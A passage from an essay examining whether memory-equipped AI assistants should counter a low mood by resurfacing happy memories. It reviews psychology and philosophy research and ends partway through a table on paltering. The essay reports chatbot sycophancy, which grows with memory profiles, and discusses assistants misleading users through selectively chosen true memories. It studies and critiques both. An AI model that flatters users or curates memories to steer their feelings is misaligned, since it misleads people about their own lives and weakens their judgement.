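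These findings create a problem for any rule that brings up happy memories when a user's mood is low. Most people are rarely low, so the users who trigger the rule most often will include many who are depressed. If the assistant also favors happy memories more strongly the worse someone feels, as the scoring formula in the previous section did, it will favor them most for the people they are least likely to help. Konrad and colleagues did hear from a participant with mild depression who said the hope in their memories lifted them. Some depressed people may well benefit, then, but an assistant that sees only a gloomy message can't easily tell which ones.

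### Does it matter how the person thinks about the memory?

How someone thinks about a happy memory may matter as much as which memory it is. In a 2012 experiment, the psychologists Werner-Seidler and Moulds asked people in a sad mood to recall a happy event. Some went back over what happened in detail, while others thought about it abstractly, for example by considering its causes and meaning. Going over the details improved their mood more.

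Later papers disagree about whom this helped. Greenberg and Meiran write that depressed people felt significantly better after recalling happy memories concretely. *Rethinking a Negative Event* describes the participants as formerly depressed and never-depressed people. It also notes that the advantage of concrete thinking did not reappear in an experiment with "self-defining" memories, the ones people regard as central to who they are. That is discouraging for an assistant that would remind someone of a major success, because such memories are often self-defining.

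The result looks more reliable for people without depression. *Thinking Back about a Positive Event* reports that concrete recall of a happy event increased positive feelings in ordinary volunteers, while abstract recall did not change them.

An assistant's memory store is poorly suited to concrete recall. A note such as "has had two job offers" leaves out the phone call, the place and the person the user told first. The assistant would naturally turn such a note into an argument, such as "you've had two offers, so you can't always fail." This prompts the user to think about what the offers mean, which is close to abstract thinking. The assistant could instead ask what the user was doing when the first offer came through. The user would then supply the details, but would have to do some of the remembering themselves.

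How well the memory fits the person's view of themselves may matter too. *The Vicissitudes of Positive Autobiographical Recollection as an Emotion Regulation Strategy*, a study of 39 depressed people, found that a happy memory's effect on their sadness depended on whether it matched their current sense of self. Two users could therefore react differently to memories of the same kind of success if only one still sees themselves as someone who succeeds.

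### Could a bad memory help instead?

Nourkova and Gofman argue that an opposite-mood memory can be the wrong choice even for people without depression. They imagine a student who is sad about a moderate failure in her studies. Remembering that she passed her exams makes the present look worse by comparison, while remembering the time the university threatened to expel her makes it look better. On this view, a reminder of the two job offers could hurt the job seeker, while a reminder of a much worse year could help.

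To test whether bad memories can improve mood, the researchers asked 99 psychology students to recall a happy and an unhappy event from their own lives, in separate sessions about a week apart. In two other sessions, the students invented memories for a favourite fictional character. The researchers measured mood indirectly by having the students rate how well nonsense words such as "SAFME" expressed various moods, on the theory that people project their own mood onto meaningless words.

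After the students recalled an unhappy event, their average score for positive feeling rose from 2.07 to 2.49 on a four-point scale, and their score for negative feeling fell from 2.09 to 1.76. Recalling a happy event had a weaker effect. Positive feeling barely changed, from 2.06 to 2.09, and negative feeling fell from 2.08 to 1.98.

Most other evidence points against this result. In the MoodAdaptor trial, bad memories lowered good moods and did not significantly change low ones. Across the three bad-memory procedures that Fernández-Pérez and colleagues pooled, positive feelings fell by 0.93 standard deviations. Those studies asked people directly about their feelings, so Nourkova and Gofman could reply that the participants reported what they expected to feel. But their indirect test is also open to doubt, because someone who has just described a death in the family might find a nonsense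 word cheerful by contrast, without feeling any more cheerful.

The experiment also didn't put anyone in a sad mood first, and the students had no history of psychiatric treatment, so it would be reckless to conclude that an assistant should remind a despairing user of an even worse time. The argument about comparison still gives a reason to be careful with successes that closely resemble the present failure. MoodAdaptor can't settle the matter, because it chose memories by their valence, regardless of what had caused the low mood. Someone who had just failed an exam might have seen a memory of a holiday, which invites no comparison with the exam.

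### Have AI systems been tested?

*Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews 45 systems that use language models to help people track or manage their feelings, 13 of which support journaling. But no published trial seems to have tested an AI assistant that brings up happy memories because a user is low against one that brings up other memories or none.

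The nearest studies test an easier case than showing someone an opposite-mood memory. *Eye2Recall* (2025) describes a system that tracks older adults' eye movements as they look at photos and uses a language model to ask them about what they see. Participants reported more positive and fewer negative feelings straight after one brief session. But they had come to the session to reminisce, and the system did not pick memories to oppose their mood. The study also compared feelings only before and after the session, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the memories and how much from the pleasure of an attentive conversation.

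The effect could be weaker with an assistant than it was in MoodAdaptor. MoodAdaptor's participants wrote their memories for the study, were told to prefer recent and emotional ones, and gave the happy ones an average rating of 7.6 out of 9. An assistant would have only what the user happened to mention, perhaps in a request to reword a thank-you email. The participants also stopped to write about each memory, whereas a user might skim past a sentence in a reply. But an assistant can connect the memory to what the user has just said and respond if the user reacts badly, which MoodAdaptor could not do.

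### When the software misjudges a memory

People had also told MoodAdaptor which of their memories were happy, information that an assistant usually lacks. In December 2014, the web designer Eric Meyer described what can happen when software guesses. Facebook's Year in Review feature made a cheerful album out of a user's photos from the past year. Meyer's young daughter Rebecca had died that year, and he had been avoiding the feature. Facebook showed him an advertisement for it that surrounded her photo with drawings of people at a party. Meyer did not think anyone had meant to hurt him, and he pointed out that the design worked well for most people.

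Better emotion detection might not have prevented this. The photo of a smiling child could have been a happy one when it was taken, and a system that labelled it "happy" would then have been right, but its meaning changed when the child died. Even people's own ratings can go out of date like this. One of MoodAdaptor's participants wrote happily that her boyfriend's sister had just had a baby and that the family was already calling the participant "Aunty". If the couple had broken up two weeks later, the software would still have listed the memory as happy and could have shown it to her the next time she felt low.

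An assistant may update its notes after a death or a break-up, but only if the user mentions it. An assistant that looks for opposite-mood memories would also be more likely than Year in Review was to bring up a painful one. When a bereaved parent feels low, it would search for their happiest memories, and many of those will be of the child who died.

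## Do selected memories change how people judge themselves?

Recalling only one side of their past may change how people describe themselves, at least for a few minutes, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for effects on mood. Some evidence suggests that recalling a happy memory can even make people judge their present life more harshly. Unlike a mood, a belief about oneself can also be mistaken, whether too favorable or too harsh.

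The job seeker has had two offers from five interviews, which is a success rate of 40%. Taken literally, "I always fail" means a rate of zero, which is 40 percentage points too low. Suppose the assistant mentions only the two offers, and the user now thinks that about 80% of their interviews lead to offers. They probably feel much better, but their estimate is now about 40 points too high. They might stop applying for jobs if they underestimate their chances, or stop preparing if they overestimate them.

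### Does recalling one side of the past change self-description?

In *Self-perceptions following social interaction*, Fazio, Effrein and Falender (1981) had an experimenter ask each of 40 undergraduates questions that drew out either introverted or extraverted behaviour. The students then described themselves and met a person who was secretly working with the researchers. Both their self-descriptions and their behaviour towards this person shifted in the direction of the earlier questions.

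Most people have been both outgoing and shy at times, so the questions could work without anyone saying anything false. The researchers attribute the effect to people judging what they are like partly from what they have just said and done. A later experiment found the same effect, which persisted after participants talked to someone trained to act introverted or extraverted. That conversation also changed how participants saw themselves, so their self-views could still change after the questions.

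The students answered aloud, but when an assistant mentions two job offers, the user doesn't have to recall them. If people learn about themselves from their own answers, reading a reminder may affect them less than answering a question such as "When did an interview go well?"

*Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991), a better-known study, tested whether the effort of recalling memories also affects how people judge themselves. Forty female students in Germany described either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. Most people can think of six fairly easily but struggle to reach twelve. The students then rated their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale, with higher scores meaning more assertive.

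| Acts recalled | Self-rating after six | Self-rating after twelve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.75 |
| Unassertive | 5.2 | 6.2 | 5.70 |

Students who recalled six assertive acts saw themselves as more assertive than students who recalled six unassertive ones. When students had to recall twelve examples, those who recalled assertive acts saw themselves as less assertive than the other group. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people consider how hard the examples were to recall as well as what they recalled. Someone who has listed eleven assertive acts but struggles to find a twelfth may decide that they can't be very assertive.

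The pattern narrowly missed statistical significance in this experiment but reached it in a second one with 158 students. In a third, 78 women listened to music that supposedly made certain memories easier to recall. When they could attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music, the pattern reversed, and those who had recalled twelve assertive acts tended to rate themselves higher than those who had recalled six. If all this is right, asking a discouraged user to list ten achievements could backfire, and an assistant that supplied the achievements would spare them the difficulty of recalling them.

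The finding has not held up well. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled many studies and found a moderate effect, even after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly positive results. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog post by a critic of this research, reanalysed the data and put the typical effect close to zero. In the post's sample of 128 studies, 83% reported a significant result, but its statistical model implied that only about 8% would have done so if researchers had published every test. The post also describes two large replications of the assertiveness experiment that found no significant effect, one by Yeager and colleagues with 1,325 people and one by Groncki and colleagues with 659.

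If the number of examples makes no difference, it makes sense to average the original study's six-example and twelve-example groups. The students who recalled assertive acts then rated themselves at 5.75, and those who recalled unassertive acts at 5.70. The averages in the second experiment were also nearly equal, at 4.9 and 5.0 on a nine-point scale. On this reading, one-sided recall had almost no effect on how people rated themselves. The two large replications can't show whether this is right, because they seem to have varied only the number of examples and not which kind of act people recalled.

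One-sided recall may work mainly on people who have no settled view. Replication Index notes that people's opinions of their own assertiveness are very stable. The encyclopedia article *Self-perception theory* describes an experiment on environmental attitudes that used two questionnaires. One reminded people of their environmentally friendly acts, with questions such as "Have you ever recycled?" The other reminded them of their lapses, with questions such as "Do you always recycle?" The questionnaires influenced people with weak views more than people with strong views, who hardly changed.

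Someone who has believed for years that they are a failure may dismiss a reminder that they received two job offers. A user who started to doubt themselves this evening would be easier to influence, and also easier to influence too much.

### Can a happy memory make the present look worse?

A good memory can raise someone's opinion of their life by serving as evidence that their life is good, or lower it by making the present look worse in comparison, as described earlier. *Happiness and reminiscing* (Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger, 1985) reports signs of both effects in three experiments with 151 students. The students wrote about happy or unhappy events in their lives, then rated their happiness and life satisfaction. The World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, gives the average ratings on an 11-point scale.

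| What students wrote about | Rating after happy events | Rating after unhappy events |
|---|---|---|
| Three present events, briefly | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Three past events, briefly (first experiment) | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Three past events, briefly (second experiment) | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| One past event, vividly | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Why a past event happened | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| How a past event happened | 7.2 | 5.3 |

Students who briefly described happy events from their past rated their lives lower than students who briefly described unhappy ones, which psychologists call a contrast effect. When students recalled the events vividly, those who recalled happy ones rated their lives higher. Strack and colleagues explain that reliving an event stirs up feelings in the present, which then affect how the person judges their life.

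These results are suggestive at best. Three of the comparisons show a contrast effect, but only the one from the second experiment was statistically significant on its own, and that experiment had about nine students per group. The gaps in the first experiment and in the "why" version of the third could be due to chance. Nobody rated their life without first recalling something, so we can't tell whether happy memories lowered the ratings or unhappy memories raised them. Larger studies also failed to reproduce the main result of the ease-of-retrieval experiments, which Schwarz and Strack worked on together too.

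If the contrast effect is real, an assistant could lower a user's opinion of their life by reminding them of a success, even if the memory is true and the assistant means well. This is a risk because a stored note is usually brief and about the past. The job seeker might take an offer from last month as evidence that they can do well in interviews, but if the offer came ten years ago, they might conclude that they used to do well.

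The old offer would still disprove "I always fail", since a single success is enough, however old it is. So the same memory could correct that belief and worsen the user's overall view of their life. An assistant could reduce the risk by checking how old a success is before mentioning it, but it can't know which successes the user sees as part of a former life.

### Is a discouraged user's judgement distorted?

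A low mood brings failures to mind more easily, but this skewed set of memories can make a person's judgement more accurate if they were too optimistic to begin with. Suppose the job seeker normally believes that 60% of their interviews go well, when the true figure is 40%. If sadness lowers their estimate to 45%, the estimate is closer to the truth. People who defend happy reminders often assume that a low mood has distorted the user's judgement and that the reminder corrects it, which would be wrong in this case.

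The theory of depressive realism holds that depressed people judge some things more accurately than other people do. In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button, watch whether a green light came on, and then estimate how much control they had over it. When the light came on often regardless of what they did, students who were not depressed tended to believe they had some control. Depressed students gave more accurate estimates. If the same is true of how people judge their careers, then cheering up a depressed user with memories of past successes could restore an overly favorable view of their career.

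Dev and colleagues tested the theory again in 2022 with 246 online workers and 134 students, using a similar task and a test of overconfidence. They registered their plan in advance. People with more depressive symptoms were no less prone to illusions of control or overconfidence.

That failed replication removes a reason to think that gloomy users see themselves more clearly, but it doesn't show that they see themselves less clearly, as the case for correction requires. If depressive symptoms are unrelated to accuracy, a low mood alone is not evidence of distortion. Neither experiment asked people to judge their own past, so their judgments about a green light are weak evidence of how they would judge their careers.

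What a user says is better evidence that they are misjudging themselves than their mood is. If a user says "I always fail" and the assistant's notes record two job offers, the assistant can see the conflict without estimating how sad the user is. It could apply the same check to a cheerful user who says they "never" fail. But if a sad user says that most of their interviews have gone badly, and the notes support this, the assistant has no error to correct. It might still mention the offers to comfort them, but it could not justify doing so by saying it would make their view of themselves more accurate.

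### Do chatbots with memory agree with users too much?

An assistant that counters a user's mood with a memory is, in a sense, disagreeing with them. Chatbots often agree with users too much or flatter them, which is called sycophancy, and memory can make it worse. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, who made about 90 requests each. They gave several models personal dilemmas and had another model check whether the advice ever included a statement that the user was in the wrong.

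Adding a memory profile of the user raised sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, so memory doesn't always increase sycophancy. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

Jain and colleagues measured whether models protect a user's good opinion of themselves, but the job seeker has a low one. A sycophantic assistant could agree that they always fail, or flatter them by saying the interviewers were fools. Either way, it would be ignoring their interview record. Bringing up the two offers would at least introduce some evidence, although a flattering assistant might choose the same two offers.

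A single conversation with a sycophantic model can change how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model were more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. The model influenced them through its opinions, so we can't tell from this result whether selected memories would have as strong an effect.

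Memory can also distort how a model interprets people's feelings. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models how someone in a short story would feel. Adding an unrelated profile of the user significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 85% correct to 65% with a privileged user's profile and 62% with a disadvantaged user's. An assistant that tries to correct how a user sees themselves may therefore have a skewed view of that user too.

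### Osler's worry about the stories people tell about themselves

In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) is concerned with a slower effect. She starts from the idea that people build a story about who they are partly from memories kept outside their heads, in diaries, photos and other people. A friend or sister also questions the story. Osler's sister would agree that Osler is bossy but would doubt her if she called herself quiet.

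Chatbots can now play a similar part, but Osler argues that they are too agreeable to do it well. Users can get a chatbot to approve of the story they prefer by choosing what to tell it and how to prompt it, and the approval feels as if it came from someone else. In her most extreme example, a Replika companion confirmed a man's belief that he was a trained assassin before he was arrested in 2021 over a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. According to Futurism, Osler told the Wall Street Journal that personalisation can also make such stories "sound more real" and "box you in".

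This argument seems to favour bringing up memories that run against a user's mood, because they challenge the story instead of confirming it. Osler also discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Anna Bortolan that digital records can help depressed people hold on to a fuller sense of themselves. For example, a mood tracker might show someone that their previous low periods passed within a few weeks. But that record includes the low periods, so the example supports showing people the whole pattern more than showing them only the good parts.

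Osler is wary of selecting only good memories. Her example is the short videos that Apple's Photos app makes from users' pictures. A video of family Christmases set to sentimental music suggests a loving family, but the app may have left out the angry faces. Someone who remembers a relationship as abusive could start to doubt their own memory if every stored picture shows affection. An assistant that brought up happy moments with a former partner whenever the user felt low could cause the same doubt.

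Users may find it hard to dispute such a selection. Osler thinks people tend to treat a chatbot both as a companion and as an impartial machine, so they may accept its account of their lives over their own. The chatbot also writes most of the notes behind that account. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people, in which the system had created 96% without the user asking.

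Osler makes a philosophical argument and supports it with examples, so we can't learn from it how often any of this happens. But Osler identifies a risk that short experiments would miss. If the assistant mentions the two offers once, the job seeker can weigh them against the rejections. If it mentions them on every bad evening for a year, and never mentions a rejection, the job seeker may come to see the job search mainly in terms of the offers.

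### Has anyone measured this over months?

Nobody seems to have measured how an assistant's choice of memories affects how people judge themselves over months of use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier trials, including one of three weeks and one of five, that measured things like attachment to the chatbot and how much people told it about themselves.

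*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is slightly more relevant to this question. In the study, people discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good, but their intellectual humility (roughly, their willingness to accept that they might be wrong) did not increase. The study did not test whether their beliefs about themselves were accurate.

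The most direct evidence on memory covers only five days. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a survey, and a third's received no personal information. By the end, the memory group scored 0.09 standard deviations lower than the group without personal information on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can handle what happens in their life. That difference could easily be due to chance.

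Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so it could have missed a smaller one. The chatbot had at most four days of conversations to draw on, and nobody had told it to choose memories that contrasted with the user's mood. A better test would randomly assign people for a year to different rules for which memories the chatbot brings up. It would then ask them to estimate things researchers could check, such as how many of their job applications had led to interviews.

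## May an assistant try to change a user's mood without being asked?

It is probably fine for an assistant to remind a user of facts that contradict a false belief about themselves, even if the user didn't ask. The case for lifting a mood that fits the facts, such as grief or well-founded guilt, is much weaker. These judgements are only about the aim, since an assistant could still pursue a good aim manipulatively.

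### The case for care

A job seeker in a low mood who writes "I always fail" may not be thinking of their two job offers. A friend who saw them searching the house for keys that were on the table would point to the keys without waiting for permission. On this view, it is just as innocent for an assistant to mention the offers, because the user would want to be reminded of them.

People often try to change each other's feelings without being asked, a form of what psychologists call interpersonal emotion regulation. In a diary study from 2000, the psychologist Niall Bolger and colleagues followed couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar exam. The examinees tended to cope better when their partners gave support that they didn't notice, and tended to be in a lower mood when they did notice it. Noticing help may remind people that they need it. If so, a discouraged user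 who has to ask for a reminder might benefit less from it.

Cognitive therapy, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s, offers a closer model. The therapist treats a thought such as "I'm a failure" as a claim to test. The patient lists the evidence for and against it, then rewords it to fit both lists. The job seeker would list three failed interviews and two offers, and might end up with "I've failed more interviews than I've passed, but I can get offers." The therapist expects the patient to feel better, but the method includes the failures, so it isn't a precedent for an assistant mentioning only the offers.

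Defenders of reminders can add that not mentioning a memory has effects too. If the assistant replies only that rejection is painful, the user still believes that they always fail. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for AI journaling apps, warns that a system that intervenes too readily can feel like an interruption, but one that stays silent can miss a chance to help. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) points out that if everyone around us always agreed with us, we would have little reason to question our assumptions. This also applies to unflattering assumptions, such as the user's belief that they always fail.

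### Moods that fit the facts

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when the situation is the way the emotion presents it. Fear fits danger, grief fits a loss, guilt fits one's own wrongdoing and anger fits mistreatment. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that an emotion can be fitting even when it isn't good to feel it, just as a cruel joke can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. A bereaved person's grief can therefore be fitting even if they might be better off with less of it.

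An emotion can also be the right kind but the wrong intensity. The job seeker has lost a job they wanted, so some disappointment fits, but despair about every future interview doesn't. A general gloom that isn't about anything in particular is harder to call fitting, which helps the case for care. But an assistant that only estimates how low someone feels can't tell these states apart, so it would treat grief at a funeral and an irrational slump the same way.

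Relieving an emotion that fits the situation can also remove a reason to act. Philosophers have discussed this most carefully in connection with drugs that might weaken or erase memories. *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, by Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu, describes a case in which a drunk driver hits you and the hospital gives you a treatment that makes your memory of the accident less emotional. When the driver later asks for forgiveness, you might give it too easily, because genuine forgiveness involves overcoming resentment and you would have little to overcome.

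*Memory-Modulation* retells a similar example by the philosopher Alexandre Erler. Classmates bullied two friends, Elisabeth and Sonya. Years later, Sonya happily goes to the bullies' parties, but Elisabeth wants an apology first. Elisabeth then takes propranolol, a drug that in this example dulls painful memories, and treats the bullies as if she had forgiven them, although they never apologised. She seems happier but has given up a reasonable demand.

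An assistant could have a milder version of this effect without any drug. Suppose a user is angry because their manager humiliated them in a meeting, and the assistant brings up the time the same manager praised their work. The memory is true and might calm the user, but it might also persuade them to drop a complaint they had good reason to make.

Resurfacing a memory is easier to defend than erasing one with a drug, because it leaves the user with more of their past in view, and they can answer back or ignore the reminder. Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, conclude that individuals may decide for themselves how to modify their memories, as long as they don't harm others or themselves in certain ways and have no duty to keep the memory. That conclusion protects a person who chooses to feel differently, but it doesn't permit an assistant to make the choice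 for them.

### Do some people prefer to stay sad?

An assistant that lifts a user's low mood also assumes that the user wants to leave it. Millgram, Joormann and colleagues (2015), in *Sad as a Matter of Choice?*, tested this assumption in three experiments comparing students diagnosed with depression to students who weren't depressed. In the first, the students saw ten sad, ten happy and ten neutral pictures, and after each one chose to see either the same picture again or a black screen. The depressed students looked again at 5.4 of the sad pictures on average, and the others at 3.6. Both groups looked again at nearly all the happy ones.

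In the second experiment, students heard short clips of sad, neutral and happy music, then chose a piece to hear in full. Among the depressed students, 62% picked a sad piece, compared with 24% of the others. In the third, the researchers taught students to change their reaction to a picture by thinking about it differently. The depressed students were about as good at this as the others, but they more often used it in ways that would keep or increase their sadness.

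Millgram and colleagues suggest that depressed people may be more motivated to feel sad, perhaps because sadness is familiar. They don't claim that depressed people prefer sadness to happiness. On a scale from 1 to 7, the depressed students in the first group rated their desire to feel happiness at 6.4 and their desire to feel sadness at 2.1.

Yoon, Verona and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?*, repeated the music experiment with 76 female students, half of them depressed, and asked for their reasons. The depressed students were again more likely to choose sad music (21 of 38, compared with 5 of the 38 others). But 13 of those 21 said they had chosen it because it was relaxing, calming or soothing, and only 3 gave reasons to do with negative emotion. After hearing their preferred music, the depressed group also reported more happiness and less sadness than at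 the start of the session. This last result is less certain because the students first rated their feelings in general, then rated how the music made them feel.

Calm isn't the whole explanation either. In a further test with pairs of clips, depressed students chose calm sad music over calm happy music 43% of the time, compared with 20% for the other students. If they had wanted only calm, the happy clip would have suited them equally well. *Sad as a Matter of Evidence* proposes that sad material appeals to depressed people because it confirms how they already see themselves. In interviews for *Music Use for Mood Regulation*, most of a small group of young people with depressive tendencies said that music matching their mood comforted them. One said that she was still sad afterwards but that it felt "less heavy", as if someone understood.

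Some people also avoid pleasant emotions. PsyPost's *Depressed individuals tend to avoid experiencing positive emotions, study finds* (2024) covers a later study by Millgram and colleagues, in which depressed students were more likely than others to distract themselves from these emotions in daily life.

These explanations call for different responses. A user who wants calm or company might find even an accurate list of their successes jarring. A user who seeks out sadness because it confirms a harsh view of themselves might benefit from evidence against that view, though they may also resist it. None of these studies tested memories, and nearly all the participants were students, so an assistant can't use them to determine which kind of user it is talking to. They are still a good reason not to assume that every sad user wants to be cheered up.

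### Soft and hard paternalism

Acting for someone's good without their agreement is paternalism, and philosophers usually distinguish a soft and a hard form. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could pull him back without violating his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

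This is soft paternalism, which permits interference when a person's choice isn't fully their own, for instance because they lack a key fact or are too upset to think. Joel Feinberg, the philosopher who did most to develop the distinction between soft and hard paternalism, also allowed brief interference to find out whether the choice was voluntary. Hard paternalism permits holding the man back even if he knew about the bridge, had thought it over and wanted to take the risk.

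A reminder is far gentler than grabbing someone's arm, and some philosophers would not count it as paternalism, because it leaves the user free to do anything they could do before. The distinction is still useful because it separates an assistant that supplies something the user is missing from one that has decided the user ought to feel differently. Four users show why this difference matters.

Soft paternalism fits the case of the user who says "I always fail" well. The belief is false, the assistant has evidence against it, and the user has given no sign of wanting to ignore that evidence. The user also expects a reply, so correcting the claim is hardly an intrusion. But this justifies correcting only the word "always." If the user answers, "I know about the offers, I just want to be miserable tonight," they have the facts. An assistant that then keeps bringing up successes until they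 cheer up has moved to hard paternalism.

A user whose mother died last month is sad for an obvious reason, and the assistant has no error to correct. Bringing up a promotion to distract them would be hard paternalism, and probably tactless. But grief often comes with beliefs that can be false. If the user writes that they never visited their mother, and the memory store has notes on monthly train journeys to see her, the assistant could gently mention the journeys. That might relieve some self-reproach without trying to lessen the grief. Many bereaved people want to talk about happy memories of the person who died, but others can't yet bear to, and the user is much better placed than the assistant to judge when to start.

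Whether a mood fits the user's situation can't fully settle whether an assistant should try to change it. The mother will still be dead in ten years, so the loss will still be a reason for grief, yet few people think the user should feel as bad then as now. At some point, a friend might reasonably try to lift their mood. An assistant with only text to go on would find it hard to tell when that point had come.

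Suppose a user let a colleague take the blame for the user's mistake and now feels terrible. The assistant could truthfully list the times the user helped that colleague. But the guilt is pushing the user to own up, and if it fades too soon, they may stay silent and leave the colleague with the blame. Paternalism concerns only the good of the person being helped, so it doesn't cover this harm to the colleague. Even if the user welcomed the reminder, they could not accept that harm on the colleague's behalf.

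Writing about a much graver setting, Hurley (2022) argues in *Combat Trauma and the Moral Risks of Memory* that soldiers' painful emotional memories of the harm they did may help them make amends and quietly accept their part in it. She also says that post-traumatic stress disorder has no moral value and that soldiers should get help for it. By the same reasoning, the assistant shouldn't leave the user to suffer as if suffering were good in itself.

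If the guilty user concludes "I'm a terrible person", they are judging themselves as a whole, like the job seeker, and the assistant can question that judgement without excusing what they did. It could also choose a happy memory that gives them a reason to confess, such as a time they apologised to a friend and saved the friendship.

**The elated user about to take a large financial risk.** At midnight, a user who has just received a bonus writes that they can't lose and are going to put their savings into a single cryptocurrency. Two years ago, they told the assistant that they had lost $8,000 on a similar bet and wished they had slept on it. Of the four cases, this is the closest to Mill's bridge, because temporary excitement could lead to a lasting loss and a short delay would do little harm.

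The aim still matters, and a reminder of the $8,000 bears on the decision. Mentioning the user's divorce might lower their mood just as effectively, but it would tell them nothing about the investment. The assistant should also allow that the user may have thought it through. If they reply that they remember the loss, have kept enough to live on and accept the risk, any further attempt to dampen their mood is hard paternalism. Many people who would happily let an assistant cheer up the job seeker would object to one that dampened this user's mood, but the justification is at least as good.

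### Is an assistant enough like a friend?

The case for care relies heavily on what friends and therapists do, and an assistant isn't quite either. Therapy may be a good model for how to question a harsh belief, but it is a poor precedent for doing so uninvited, because a therapist's client has usually come for help and agreed on what to work on. A friend's unrequested reminder is a closer precedent.

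Friends usually know more than an assistant does about how someone is feeling. They hear the user's voice and may remember that one of the job offers ended badly. The assistant does have an exact record, and it is available at two in the morning, when a discouraged person may have nobody else to talk to. But it often has to guess what kind of relationship it has with the user. Earp and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that the right behaviour for an AI system depends on the role it fills, as it does between teachers and students or bosses and employees. Manzini and colleagues point out that general-purpose assistants shift between roles, so a student using one to learn coding may start confiding in it. A memory that the student would welcome from a confidant could be startling during a coding lesson.

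Scale also changes the problem. Suppose 5% of reminders hurt the person who gets them. A friend who offers ten a year will hurt someone about once every two years, while an assistant that offers a million a day will do so 50,000 times a day. The benefits grow in proportion, so scale alone doesn't make the practice wrong. But a flawed rule would lead the assistant to make the same mistake with everyone the rule covers, perhaps every bereaved user at once, whereas friends make different mistakes.

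A friend who misjudges a remark also has to live with the consequences. Manzini and colleagues note that an assistant is immune to the ordinary ways people hold each other to account, such as disappointment, anger and loss of respect. Users can complain or turn memory off, but then they are dealing with the developer, which Manzini and colleagues call a third party to the relationship. The developer can make decisions that affect users while facing few comparable consequences. It may also have its own reasons for wanting users to feel good. Lee (2024), writing about assistants with long-term memory in *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications*, warns that the pursuit of profit often conflicts with users' long-term well-being.

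A reminder from an assistant may also seem to mean more than it does. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) audited six chatbots and listed memory recall, a warm tone and simulated typing among the features that create an illusion of care. When a friend brings up the job offers, the job seeker also learns that someone who knows them thinks well of them. If an assistant brings up successes whenever anyone feels low, its reminder doesn't show that it thinks well of this user. The offers are still just as good as evidence, but the user may mistake the reminder for a vote of confidence.

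Kim and colleagues' first principle for journaling apps is that reflection should start with the user. They cite a study in which people regarded their journals as a sacred space and often found unrequested AI prompts intrusive while writing in them. That finding may apply less to a chat, because someone who writes to an assistant expects an answer. Manzini and colleagues want assistants to benefit users when users ask for it and in the way they expect. A strict reading of this would rule out every unrequested reminder, but a user who tells an assistant "I always fail" could well expect it to question the word "always".

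Kim and colleagues also recommend offering support that the user can accept, postpone or reject. For the job seeker, the assistant could say that "always" doesn't match what they have told it before, and ask whether they want to go through their past interviews or just talk about today's. This corrects the false belief a little, even if the user chooses to talk about today. The assistant also learns what the user thinks would help, which it can't learn from an estimate of their mood.

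## Can showing someone only true memories be manipulation?

Showing someone only true memories can be manipulation, because an assistant that chooses which memories a user sees can mislead them about their own life. Scholars define manipulation in several ways, but under all the main definitions it is manipulative to hide a relevant bad memory from someone who is about to resign. It is not manipulative to openly remind a user of a past job offer when they say "I always fail". Scholars disagree mostly about whether an assistant manipulates a user by quietly favouring happy memories for months.

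### How true statements mislead

Selective emphasis means saying only true things while choosing which of them the listener notices. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Sunstein describes a homeowner who stresses to a naive buyer that the house has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. The buyer ends up with a false belief even though the seller has not lied.

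*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as actively using true statements to create a misleading impression. It differs from keeping quiet because the palterer says something that changes what the listener believes. An assistant that mentions a user's two job offers but leaves out the rejections is also saying something, so if it misleads the user, paltering is the closest comparison.

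In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating with a buyer who was secretly working with the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial use than for housing, and the buyer planned to use it commercially. When the students asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others answered, truthfully, that they had only developed residential property before.

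| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty once sellers knew the plan (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
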